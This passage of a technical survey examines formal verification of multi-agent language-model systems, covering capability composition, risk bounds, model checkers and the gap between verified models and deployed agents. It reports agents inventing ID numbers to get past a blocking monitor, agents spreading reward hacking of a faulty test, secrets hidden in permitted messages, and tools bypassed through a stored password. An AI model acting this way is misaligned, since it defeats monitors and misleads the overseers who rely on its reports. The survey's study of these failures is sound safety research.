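This can't happen if every rule has only one prerequisite, because anything the team can reach is then reachable from a single capability that one member has. Spera acknowledges that the effect was already known in logic programming, Petri nets and computer security, and that his example is deliberately simple. His contribution is to apply the effect to the tools and skills of AI agents.

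Capabilities in this model never disappear, so checking is much easier than for communicating machines. One closure computation on the pooled capabilities checks the whole team in time linear in the size of the rules. But the model ignores the order of events. In the invoice system, the worker should be able to pay and the orchestrator should pass on corrections. The violation happened because a correction arrived at the wrong moment, and a list of capabilities doesn't include timing.

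Spera also measured how often real tasks contain steps with several joint prerequisites. He used 900 records of tasks that involve multiple tools, from two public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Share with a joint dependency |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 500 | 47.4% |
| TaskBench DAG | 400 | 36.5% |
| Both | 900 | 42.6% |

These are ordinary dependencies between tools, such as an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking, so the 42.6% does not measure how many agent teams can cause harm. The tools in a record may also belong to the same agent. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the records by hand, with substantial agreement. Spera plans to repeat the measurement on two more datasets.

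The figure suggests that a model with only one-to-one dependencies would misdescribe many tasks. In ToolBench runs where parallel steps finished at different times, a planner using such a model started a step before all its prerequisites were ready in 21.4% of cases with joint dependencies.

### Testing pairs and larger groups

Spera's example extends to any number of agents. Suppose a harm needs m ingredients and each of m agents has a different one. Any group of fewer than m agents lacks an ingredient, so it passes the test. Companies sometimes create this situation on purpose, for example by splitting the authority for large transfers among three agents so that no one or two of them can misuse it. Testing those agents singly and in pairs reveals nothing about what all three could do together.

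A team of 30 agents has this many groups:

| Size of group | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 435 |
| 3 | 4,060 |
| 5 | 142,506 |
| 10 | 30,045,015 |
| 15 | 155,117,520 |

In Spera's model, every part of a safe team is also safe, so one check of the full team covers all these groups. For communicating machines, checking the full team is the PSPACE-complete problem that testing small groups was meant to avoid.

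The result of testing a small group also depends on how the test treats the missing agents. If the test leaves them out, it can miss violations that occur only when they take part. If it allows them to do anything, it can't miss a violation, but it may raise false alarms. For example, a worker in the invoice system fails such a test even when the real orchestrator never sends corrections. A contract allows the missing agents to do only what somebody has proved they can do.

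### Verifying the institution instead of the agents

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that verifying the rules that govern a group of agents takes less work than verifying the agents. By their count, verifying N agents takes N individual checks and N(N − 1)/2 checks of pairs, so the work grows as N². They propose a governance graph whose nodes are standings such as "active", "warned" and "suspended". A monitor watches each agent's public actions and moves any agent that breaks a rule to another standing. The designers verify this graph once, which takes the same amount of work for any N, and the monitor then tracks N agents, so the total work grows as N.

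The N² figure is too low for a complete check of the agents because it counts only pairs, which leaves out every harm that needs three or more agents. If anything, this strengthens the case for checking something other than the agents, but the order-N figure for institutions has a similar gap.

Pierucci and colleagues mainly argue that a sanction larger than any agent's gain from misbehaving makes misbehaviour unprofitable. Their inequality covers only the case where one agent deviates while all the others comply. Suppose the sanction is 10 and no agent can gain more than 8 by itself. If three agents can gain 20 each by acting together, each is still 10 better off after the sanction. This is a serious omission because collusion is one of the main dangers the paper describes. To rule out collusion, the designers would need a limit on what any group could gain, and that limit may depend on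 the number of agents.

Each agent also moves through the governance graph independently. In the example of the invented supplier, one agent registers a supplier and another pays a registered supplier. If both actions are permitted, neither agent's standing changes. The monitor could check for the combination, but somebody would first have to identify it as dangerous. A sanction also comes after the violation, which is too late if the property requires that the violation never happen.

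Separate verification does work when every harmful action has to pass through one component that can block it. For example, if a payment tool refuses any invoice that differs from the approved version, checking the tool once is enough for any number of worker agents. In contract notation, the tool guarantees the property without assuming anything about the agents or their incentives.

### Adding up collision risks for pairs of drones

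When engineers can't prove that something will never happen, they may still be able to put an upper limit on its probability. A common tool is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal use pairwise checks to estimate the collision risk for a team of simulated drones, which exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. They first train a decision tree to imitate each drone's neural network. With five drones, the trees choose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the collision risk for each pair of drones, and Farooq and Iqbal add these risks to get the estimate for the team.

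| Drones | Pairs | Estimated collision risk | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10%, from checking all three together |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.2%, from simulating the neural networks |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38%, from simulation |
| 10 | 45 | about 1.35%, if each pair has a risk of 0.03% | none |

Pairs are a natural choice because every collision involves two drones in the same cell. The union bound counts a run with several colliding pairs more than once, so Farooq and Iqbal expect it to overestimate the risk more as teams grow. With ten drones, the estimate is 1.35%, which exceeds their safety limit of 1% even though each pair has a very low risk. Without a direct result for ten drones, it's unclear how much of the 1.35% is overestimation.

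A pair's risk still depends on the other drones, whose messages and positions affect how the pair moves. Farooq and Iqbal replace the other drones with random behaviour estimated from 1,000 recorded runs. They assume that a few local facts, such as a drone's region of the grid and its number of neighbours, predict its behaviour well enough. The resulting error has no proven limit. They allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, which could add up to 1.68 points across the 21 pairs in a group of seven drones. This alone would exceed the 1% limit, although they conclude that the total would stay below it.

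Another gap is that the decision trees don't always match the neural networks. A tree that differs from its network in 2.1% of decisions could differ several times in a run of 200 steps, and the study's worst-case formula then gives a limit above 100%, which is useless. The evidence that the result carries over to the networks therefore comes from simulation.

### Dividing a risk budget along a chain

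Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use the union bound to choose which agents should carry out a task. They represent the options as a graph without cycles, where each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a possible team. An agent's loss measures how badly it violates a requirement, for example how close a drone comes to an obstacle. A team's loss is the largest loss of any member. Given a risk budget α, such as 10%, each team has a lowest threshold that its loss exceeds with probability at most α. The goal is to find the team with the smallest such threshold.

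A graph can have exponentially many paths, so the algorithm, BucketedVaR, builds the best one step by step:

1. Divide the budget into d equal portions.
2. Go through the nodes in order. For each node and each amount of budget, consider every agent that leads there and every way to split the budget between that agent and the path before it.
3. Run the agent on sample inputs and find the loss that it exceeds with a probability equal to its share of the budget.
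4. Keep the path with the smallest maximum loss, along with its outputs, which become the inputs for the next agent.

With n samples and |V| nodes, this takes time proportional to n(d + 1)²|V|². If one agent exceeds the threshold in at most 7% of runs and another in at most 3%, the union bound implies that the team exceeds it in at most 10%, even if the losses are correlated.

Shabadi and Alur's proof that the result is close to the best possible assumes that losses are independent. If they are, and there are enough samples and portions, then with a budget of 10% the threshold is at most the one that the best team exceeds in 9.5% of runs. In tests with artificial losses, the estimates were reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but poor when the losses were perfectly correlated. If ten agents each fail in 1% of runs but always fail together, the team fails in 1% of runs, while the union bound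 is 10%.

The guarantee for a finite number of samples is much weaker than the accuracy seen in practice. On control tasks with 10,000 samples, the estimates were within a few percentage points of their targets. For a chain of eight agents with that many samples, 100 portions and 95% confidence, the theorem bounds the error at about 26 percentage points. Reducing that bound to one point would take about seven million samples.

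The method also assumes that each loss depends only on what one agent does. Registering a supplier and paying a registered supplier might each have a loss of zero, so the largest loss is zero and the algorithm would classify the team as harmless, even if the two actions together cause harm. The graph also has no cycles, so two agents can't send work back and forth without limit.

### Probabilistic contracts for one agent

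A contract can also include a probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for an agent, using a care robot as their example. The first layer checks that the robot's plan follows its instructions and the rules. The second checks that the robot is permitted to operate in the building's conditions, and the third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption for the next.

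The paper assigns these layers illustrative success probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. The probability that all three succeed depends on how their failures are related:

| What is known | Probability that all three layers succeed |
|---|---|
| only the three separate probabilities | at least 77.0% |
| the layers fail independently | 78.7% |
| the second layer succeeds in 94% of cases that pass the first, and the third in 96% of cases that pass both | 85.7% |

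The first line applies the union bound again, adding the failure probabilities to get 23%. The last line multiplies conditional probabilities, so it doesn't assume independence, but it requires estimating how each layer performs on the cases that reach it. These estimates are difficult to make because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, and an update to the language model can invalidate old estimates.

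Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound that adds the probabilities that two layers fail together. It is an upper bound, not a better lower bound as they claim, because it overcounts cases in which all three layers fail. In their example it gives 83.0%, while the exact formula with the same failure rates gives 82.6%.

The three layers cover a single agent and don't check whether messages from other agents are trustworthy. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person. Even with such a layer, each agent in a team would need a much higher probability of keeping its contracts. If eight agents each kept their contracts with a probability of 85.7%, and safety required all of them to do so, the union bound would not guarantee any positive probability of safety.

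## What verification tools achieve on language-model agent systems

Current tools can check every joint run of a handful of language-model agents in under a minute, as long as the formal model covers only how the agents coordinate. Tools that accept much larger inputs either search something smaller than the set of global states or skip the search by generating the agents' programs in a way that rules out certain errors.

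### Repairing a protocol with a model checker

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, have a language model write the rules by which a team of agents coordinates, and use a model checker to find the mistakes:

1. The language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of the task. It lists the agents, the channels on which they can send messages, and the resources they share. Most of these resources are locks, which only one agent can hold at a time.
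2. It writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a simple language for describing algorithms. Where an agent will have to make a decision, such as whether to approve a draft, the program lists the options without choosing one.
3. A translator turns the programs into TLA+, a formal language that describes how a system can move from one state to the next. The model checker TLC then searches all the reachable global states.
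4. If TLC finds a bad state, the language model receives the run that leads there and revises the agents' programs. The last two steps repeat until TLC finds no more bad states.

The main type of bad state is a deadlock, in which no agent can proceed although some haven't finished. In one task, a developer agent could hold the code repository and wait for the build server while a testing agent holds the build server and waits for the repository. TLC also checks for states in which two agents hold the same lock, and for runs that end with a lock still held or a message unread. To keep the model finite, it treats a queue of more than three messages as a violation too. It doesn't check whether the agents do the task well, or whether they ever finish.

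In the largest task, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers send data to an analyst, who returns figures. A reviewer approves each section or sends it back, and an editor then assembles the paper. In the first version of the protocol, the analyst stopped after handling one request from each researcher. TLC found a run of 97 steps in which the reviewer asked for a revision and the researcher sent new data to an analyst who had already stopped. The researcher then waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. The language model changed the analyst's program to keep working until every researcher had finished, then fixed a similar fault in the reviewer's program. TLC searched the 7.7 million states of the repaired version in 45 seconds and found no violation.

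Xia and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks with three to seven agents each. Thirty protocols passed the first check, and the others needed one to four repairs. Only four of the 16 hardest tasks passed the first check. All nine tasks with locks but no messages passed it, because the language model had every agent take its locks in alphabetical order, a standard precaution that keeps agents from waiting for each other in a circle.

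### How the number of states grows with the team

The final models had between 30 and 7.7 million states, and TLC checked each one in under 60 seconds. The growth is clearest in the tasks without messages. In one, agents work on a shared codebase. Another is the dining philosophers puzzle, in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat.

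| Agents (and locks) | States, shared codebase | States, dining philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 525 | 336 |
| 5 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 7 | 2.1 million | 867,000 |

With n agents, these numbers are close to 8ⁿ and 7ⁿ, so the growth is ordinary state explosion. Verifying the codebase task with seven agents took 57 seconds. If each additional agent multiplied the time by eight, ten agents would take about eight hours and twelve would take three weeks.

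The number of channels is a poor predictor of the number of states. One task with seven agents and 20 channels has 12,000 states, while the survey-paper task has 17 channels and 7.7 million states. A channel can add states because messages may be waiting in it, but it can also remove states because a receiver can't continue until its message arrives.

Xia and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that checking time doesn't follow the number of states. The three slowest tasks are among the five with the most states, and 37 of the 48 tasks have fewer than 100,000 states, which a model checker can usually search within seconds.

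The 60-second limit also applies only to the final models, some of which are simplified. Five of the 29 repair attempts were made because TLC ran out of time, and they shortened the queues or simplified how agents retry failed steps. The proof doesn't cover any behaviour that these changes removed. Xia and colleagues separately reran five tasks that have many channels, with room for three, five and seven messages per channel and a limit of 300 seconds. Four tasks passed at all three settings. The fifth, a manufacturing task with seven agents, ran out of time in every run.

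### Searching one workflow graph instead of a product

Many frameworks let developers describe an agent system as a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as a language-model call, a tool call or a human decision, and each edge leads to a possible next step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts this graph from programs written in four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks it before the system runs.

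One check looks for dead ends. In an email workflow, for example, a developer might add a step that drafts replies to ordinary messages but forget to connect it to the step that sends the replies. Another check could enforce a simple version of the payment rule by removing every node where a person gives approval, then looking for a path from the start to the payment tool. If there is one, the workflow can pay without approval.

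Agentproof translates each rule about the order of events into a small automaton, usually with two or three states, and searches all reachable pairs of a workflow node and an automaton state. The largest search in the researchers' tests covered 24 pairs, from a 12-node graph and a two-state automaton. The number of states can also grow exponentially if a developer combines rules into one automaton. Fifteen rules with three states each would produce up to 3¹⁵ states, or about 14 million, while checking the rules one at a time needs at most 45 pairs per node.

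Agentproof's structural checks, such as the one for dead ends, took about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes. The 18 workflows in the main test had only 5 to 12 nodes. Agentproof found structural defects in five of them and found that ten had no human approval step. Xavier and colleagues wrote these workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so the results show what the tool can detect but not how common such defects are in practice.

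A graph of 5,000 nodes is easier to check than a team of seven agents because the search tracks only one position in the graph at a time, while for a team it must track a position for each agent. Xavier and colleagues define a run as a single path through the graph, so when a workflow splits into parallel branches, the search follows one branch at a time and does not check how their steps might interleave.

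This can hide violations. For example, a rule might require a person to review each drafted email before the next draft. If a workflow has two parallel branches that each draft an email and then have it reviewed, every path through the graph obeys the rule, but when both branches run at once, both drafts can come before either review. The six-move violation in the invoice system is similar, since the worker's own path looks safe.

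The search can also raise false alarms, because it follows every edge, including combinations of branches that the program's conditions would never allow.

### Why many systems are easier than the worst case

TLC visits global states one at a time. Model checkers can avoid much of this work in several ways when a system has a suitable structure.

**Partial-order reduction** skips orderings of the agents' steps that make no difference to the property being checked. The two agents that each count from 0 to 999 without communicating have a million global states. If the property concerns only where each agent ends up, the checker can let the first agent finish before the second starts, which leaves 1,999 states. This reduction isn't valid for a property such as "the agents are never both at 500", since the chosen order skips that state. Partial-order reduction helps most when agents mostly work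 alone, such as a worker reading a long contract, and less when they interact often. If two agents request the same lock, for example, the checker has to try both orders.

**Symmetry reduction** treats states as equal if they differ only in which of several identical agents is doing what. For the ten workers in the invoice system, it cut the combinations of their local states from about a billion to 19,448. Two language-model agents with different prompts can count as identical if they are permitted the same actions, because the verification model includes only those actions.

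A precaution against deadlock can destroy the symmetry, though. Seven philosophers at a round table are no longer interchangeable if the forks are numbered 1 to 7 in order and everyone takes the lower-numbered fork first, because the philosopher between forks 7 and 1 reaches in the opposite direction from the others.

**Symbolic model checking** represents a large set of states with one formula, often stored as a binary decision diagram. In a system with 30 yes-or-no facts, the formula "fact 1 is true" stands for 2²⁹, or about 537 million, states. The checker computes the successors of the whole set in one operation instead of listing its members.

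Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, measured how much this can help. Their tool checks which outcomes a team of agents can force, and they tested it on an artificial system in which agents control a counter. The tool took over 27 hours to check nearly 500,000 states one by one. The symbolic version handled more than three million states in under an hour and a half, over 100 times as many states per hour. A counter suits decision diagrams well because a set such as the values up to 1,500 needs only a few nodes per binary digit.

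The symbolic version also checked a model of a cyberattack in which one attacker faces two defenders on five servers, covering more than a million states in under an hour. The agents in both tests follow simple rules and don't use language models.

The difficulty also depends on which property the tool checks. In another test, several processes compete for a shared resource, and the tool must decide whether each process can guarantee that it won't wait forever.

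| Processes | States | Time with ATL\*AS | Time with an older tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 257 | 21 seconds | 17 hours |

The older tool supports a more general logic and uses less efficient algorithms. Even so, a run of 17 hours on 257 states shows that reasoning about strategies can be much harder than searching for a bad state, and that the number of states alone doesn't predict the running time.

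### Generating programs that cannot deadlock

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, generate the agents' programs from a single description of what the whole team should do, instead of checking programs that are already written. A developer writes this description as a global workflow based on message sequence charts, which draw each agent as a vertical line and each message as an arrow from one line to another. A program called ZipperGen then derives a separate program for each agent.

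Every message in the global workflow has a sender and a receiver, so no agent should wait for a message that nobody sends. But the agents must also agree on which part of the workflow they are in. In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. An executor carries out the plan, and an orchestrator combines the result with the review, if there is one. If the orchestrator reads whichever message arrives first, it may read the result before the review, and the run can then no longer finish as the workflow requires.

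ZipperGen solves this by adding messages. The planner tells the orchestrator whether there will be a review, which determines what the orchestrator waits for. Loops also need added messages. If one agent decides whether to repeat a step that involves another agent, it has to tell that agent its decision in every round.

Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs carry out the global workflow and can't deadlock, and they checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee holds for every well-formed workflow in their language, with any finite number of agents. ZipperGen processes the text of the workflow piece by piece and never builds the global states, so it avoids state explosion.

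The agents communicate through queues of unlimited length, which make reachability undecidable for arbitrary programs as soon as two agents exchange requests and replies. ZipperGen avoids this problem because it never has to analyse an arbitrary set of programs.

This approach treats calls to language models and tools as black boxes, so the proof holds for any values they return of the right type. A language model can also write the workflow while the system is running, and the same guarantee applies if the workflow is well-formed. Writing the workflow is easier for the language model than writing a separate program for each agent, which would require it to match every message with a receiver in every possible order of events.

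The derived programs also preserve the order of steps in the workflow. If the workflow requires a person's approval before a payment, the programs require it too. They are automatically free of deadlock, but they follow a rule about payments only if the workflow implements it correctly.

### Faults that appear when protocols are combined

Agents from different companies communicate through public protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which lets agents delegate tasks to each other. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used TLC to check several such protocols separately and in combination.

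If one protocol requires the user's consent before a sensitive action and another doesn't, an agent that uses both can avoid asking for consent by sending the request through the second. Zheng and Zhang built five combined models with a total of 21 safety conditions, and TLC found violations of 20. Checking each protocol separately would have missed all of these violations, much as Spera's theorem about capabilities suggests.

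The results are preliminary, and the researchers chose the conditions themselves, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that a protocol violates its own specification. The models contain only two or three agents, and the paper doesn't report the number of states or the running times. Small models are often enough to find faults, because a violation among three agents can usually occur in a larger system while the other agents do nothing, but small models can't prove that larger systems are safe.

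### What a survey of 38 studies found

Only two of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues verify multi-agent systems. One checks how a language model assigns tasks to robots in a factory. The other, AgentVerify, has separate rules for memory, tools, skills and human approval, and treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices. Both model the system as a single machine rather than as agents running at the same time. Dantas and colleagues place AgentVerify in their high-risk-of-bias group, which is mostly early work with thin evaluations.

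The survey of 38 studies found no general method for combining proofs, and TraceFix, AgentRFC and the work by Bollig and colleagues, which it did not include, don't supply one either. TraceFix searches the full set of global states for each team, and AgentRFC needs a new model for each combination of protocols. The method of Bollig and colleagues works for any arrangement that their language can express, but only for deadlock and the order of steps.

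According to the survey, existing tools verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software tasks can take more than a hundred. Dantas and colleagues argue that longer plans cannot be checked exhaustively because a language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at each step, but this applies only if the formal model includes the text that the language model generates. In TraceFix, each decision has just a few options, and the number of cases to check grows with the number of agents and the possible orders of their moves.

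The survey's complexity table also lists verification with alternating-time temporal logic as polynomial in the number of agents. This is misleading because the running time is polynomial only in the number of transitions between global states.

A runtime monitor avoids state explosion because it checks only the current run. AgentSpec, one of the monitors in the survey, takes a few milliseconds to evaluate each rule. But blocking unsafe actions doesn't make an agent complete its task safely. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents often tried another, for example by inventing a user's identification number. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its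 exact figures.

Dantas and colleagues consider writing formal specifications even harder than checking systems against them. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language with correct syntax in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of the translations had the right meaning. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. A model checker can't detect errors in meaning, since it only compares the system with the formula it receives.

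The evidence for most of the survey's nine main claims is thin, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of them their lowest certainty rating. One of those seven is that checking a workflow graph takes less than a second, and the only evidence for it comes from Agentproof.

### Whether any tool uses treewidth

None of these tools appears to use treewidth. TLC searches the global states directly, Agentproof searches a single graph, and ZipperGen follows the structure of a program. The symbolic checker uses decision diagrams, whose size can depend on treewidth, but it doesn't compute a tree decomposition of the communication graph.

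For teams of this size, a decomposition might not help even where the theory allows it. The seven dining philosophers form a ring, which has treewidth 2. If each eats only once, each has four contacts, two to pick up forks and two to put them down. Brafman and Domshlak's method for agents with few contacts therefore applies. But with four possible public actions per philosopher, the bound is

7 · (7 · 4 · 4)¹⁵

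or about 4 × 10³¹ checks, while TLC had to visit only 867,000 states. As the table grows, the bound eventually falls below 7ⁿ, but only from 55 philosophers onwards, when both numbers are around 10⁴⁶. An algorithm designed for rings could do far better than this general bound, but none of these tools includes one.

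## From a verified model to a deployed system

A model checker proves that a written description of the agents, called the model, satisfies a formula. The proof carries over to the running agents if every run of the real system matches a run of the model and the formula expresses what the company meant. Extra runs in the model can only cause false alarms. Omitting a move that the real agents can make is more serious, because the checker may then miss a violation that depends on that move.

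### Actions that bypass the interface

In the invoice system, the payment tool rejects any payment from a worker that is still reading. But suppose the worker can also run commands on the company's computer, and the bank password is in a file there. The worker can then write a few lines of code that send the money directly. The model doesn't include this action, so the proof covers only payments made through the tool. To extend the proof to all payments, the company has to keep the password where only the payment tool can read it.

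A proof can also rely on a check only if the check can stop the action. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) warns that safety judgments may become advisory when one agent assesses an action and a later agent carries it out. If the approver's refusal is only a chat message that the worker can ignore, the model must include the case where the worker pays anyway.

Even a permitted action can have harmful details. A model of the invoice system includes the action "pay" but usually leaves out the account number. In the study where agents invented identification numbers after a monitor blocked them, their calls were of a permitted kind but had false contents. Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems and found that six don't address such false credentials and the seventh does so only partly. A payment tool can catch invented account numbers by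 looking up each number in a register that the workers can't edit.

The free choice in the model also produces false alarms. A worker may give up on an invoice, so the model contains an endless run in which it gives up every time, and the property "every invoice eventually gets paid" fails. A real worker might almost never give up. But deleting that move from the model makes the proof depend on how the language model usually behaves, which an attacker's text or a new version of the language model can change.

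A better way to judge an alarm is to replay it. For the six-move violation, a tester can send a correction while the worker is waiting for approval and see whether the worker pays. A payment shows that the alarm was real, but even a hundred attempts without one don't show that it was false, since the worker may pay on the next attempt.

### Formulas that miss the intended meaning

Suppose somebody translates the company's rule into this formula:

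AG (pay → approved)

Here "approved" becomes true when the approver answers yes. The six-move violation satisfies the formula because the approver did answer yes, but to an older version of the invoice. A model checker would therefore report no violation in the original system. The model needs "outdated", or an equivalent term, to express what the company cares about.

Language models often make mistakes of this kind, as GPT-4o did when it translated planning problems. Dantas and colleagues describe a similar pattern for temporal logic in their survey. Leading language models get the syntax right more than 90% of the time, but no study they surveyed reduced errors in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. Some tools ask the user about ambiguous requirements, and others split a long requirement into simpler parts. Both reduce the errors but don't eliminate them.

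A modeller can catch some of these errors by planting a fault in the model. If the checker doesn't report the six-move violation in a model that contains it, the formula is wrong. This works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

### Links missing from the drawn graph

A communication graph usually shows which agents send messages to which others. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include any channel through which one agent can affect another, such as a file that both can read and write. In their consultations with companies, they found that few deliberately connect their agents, but that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A company's graph of messages could therefore have no edges even though its agents form a multi-agent system.

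Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a team in which a project manager assigns tasks to eight coders. The coders can't message each other, so the message graph is a star with treewidth 1. But all nine agents share a workspace, where any coder can change files that the others read. If we count those files as links, every agent is connected to every other and the treewidth is 8. With ten local states per agent, the table method needs 800 checks to verify a single moment for the star and a billion for the complete graph. Adding the workspace to the graph as one extra node doesn't help, because that node would have an enormous number of local states.

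Some hidden links don't weaken a proof, however. If the verified model treats each decision by a language model as a free choice, the proof already covers anything the agent might do in response to a hidden message. A hidden link weakens the proof when it changes something the verified model treats as fixed, such as a file, a lock or a database record.

For example, the company's repaired orchestrator sends each amended invoice as a new job. Suppose the invoices are files in a shared folder, and a worker reopens one after receiving approval. If another agent has replaced the file in the meantime, the worker pays an amount that nobody approved. The proof about the repaired orchestrator doesn't cover this case. To cover it, the model needs a link between the worker and every agent that can write to the folder.

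Free text needs more care when the property concerns secrets. An agent can hide forbidden information in a permitted message, as Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026). If a model has the single action "send summary", it represents a harmless summary and one that includes a bank password as the same action. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields that a program can check. In their example, a booking agent given a free-text flight request assumes the wrong departure airport, but it asks for the airport when that field is empty. Fixed fields also reduce the number of kinds of message in a model, though an agent could still hide a secret in the digits of an amount.

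Sharing model weights connects agents without adding an edge to the graph. A proof that lets each agent choose freely already covers the case where all the agents make the same mistake, but shared weights can invalidate a probability that assumes their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors independently, both miss an error only 0.25% of the time. If they run on the same language model and have the same blind spots, both could miss it as much as 5% of the time.

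### Misinformation in small networks

Measurements of one agent may not hold for a team, because agents change their behaviour in response to each other. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. One was an attacker that always defended a wrong answer. In the first round, each agent answered a question alone. In each of the next nine, it read its neighbours' answers and reasons and could change its own answer.

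The table shows the accuracy of the normal agents in the last round, on 153 factual statements and 113 maths problems.

| Arrangement | Treewidth | Facts, no attacker | Facts, one attacker | Maths, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 93.7% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Binary tree | 1 | 92.6% | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| Ring | 2 | 91.8% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Star with a ring around it | 3 | 92.9% | 66.8% | 84.8% |
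| Complete graph | 5 | 93.5% | 80.4% | 85.8% |

(Yu and colleagues call the fourth network a star, but the path lengths they report fit a star whose outer agents also form a ring.)

The results only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. The complete graph did better than the binary tree on facts and had the highest accuracy of all on maths. They also compared the rankings with a measure of how short the paths in each network are, and found an average correlation of only 0.07. Treewidth isn't a good predictor either, because it measures how hard a network is to analyse, not how easily a false claim spreads through it.

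The attacker's position at the centre may partly explain the star's poor result, but it explains little of the difference on commonsense questions, where moving the attacker to the outer ring raised the final accuracy only from 53.5% to 55.5%. The position could matter because each outer agent heard from the attacker and two others, while an agent in the complete graph heard from the attacker and four others.

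The content of the messages also mattered. When the attacker argued for stereotypes instead of false facts, the normal agents still answered correctly in almost every case, whatever the network.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to get its code past the faulty test.

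Most of the 17 experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When agents running this model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw them in the record still cheated.

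Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, that share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

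Agents weren't assigned cheating neighbours at random, so some of that difference may have other causes. The smaller experiments, in which Vaid chose what each agent saw, are better evidence that exposure causes cheating. The task also matters a lot, since no agent cheated on a second problem in the network experiment.

In some of these networks, the agents formed a 16-by-16 lattice, which has a treewidth of at least 16. With ten local states per agent, a single bag could have 10¹⁷ combinations of states. Even if a computer could check them all, a simple model that tracked only which tools the agents used would miss the cheating. The agents had five permitted tools, for listing, reading and writing files, running tests and submitting work. Cheating and honest agents used the same tools and differed only in the code they wrote.

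### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan and colleagues compared their team of nine with a single agent running on the same language model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It had to detect at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

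With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A test on one task therefore doesn't predict how the same model will do in a team on another.

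Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the main explanation. Agents in the sepsis team were less likely than the single agent to test the complete program, and less likely to fix a harm when they found one. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. After accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a language model labelled the behaviours and the researchers didn't assign them at random. In the news task, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

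Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who could change any file. If the lead were the only coder able to edit others' files, the graph's treewidth would rise from 1 to 2, so this remedy need not make verification much harder.

These three studies measure tendencies under particular conditions, and none proves a safety property. A bad state that occurs in 2% of runs is reachable, and one that never occurred in the experiments may be too.

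### Sampling the real system

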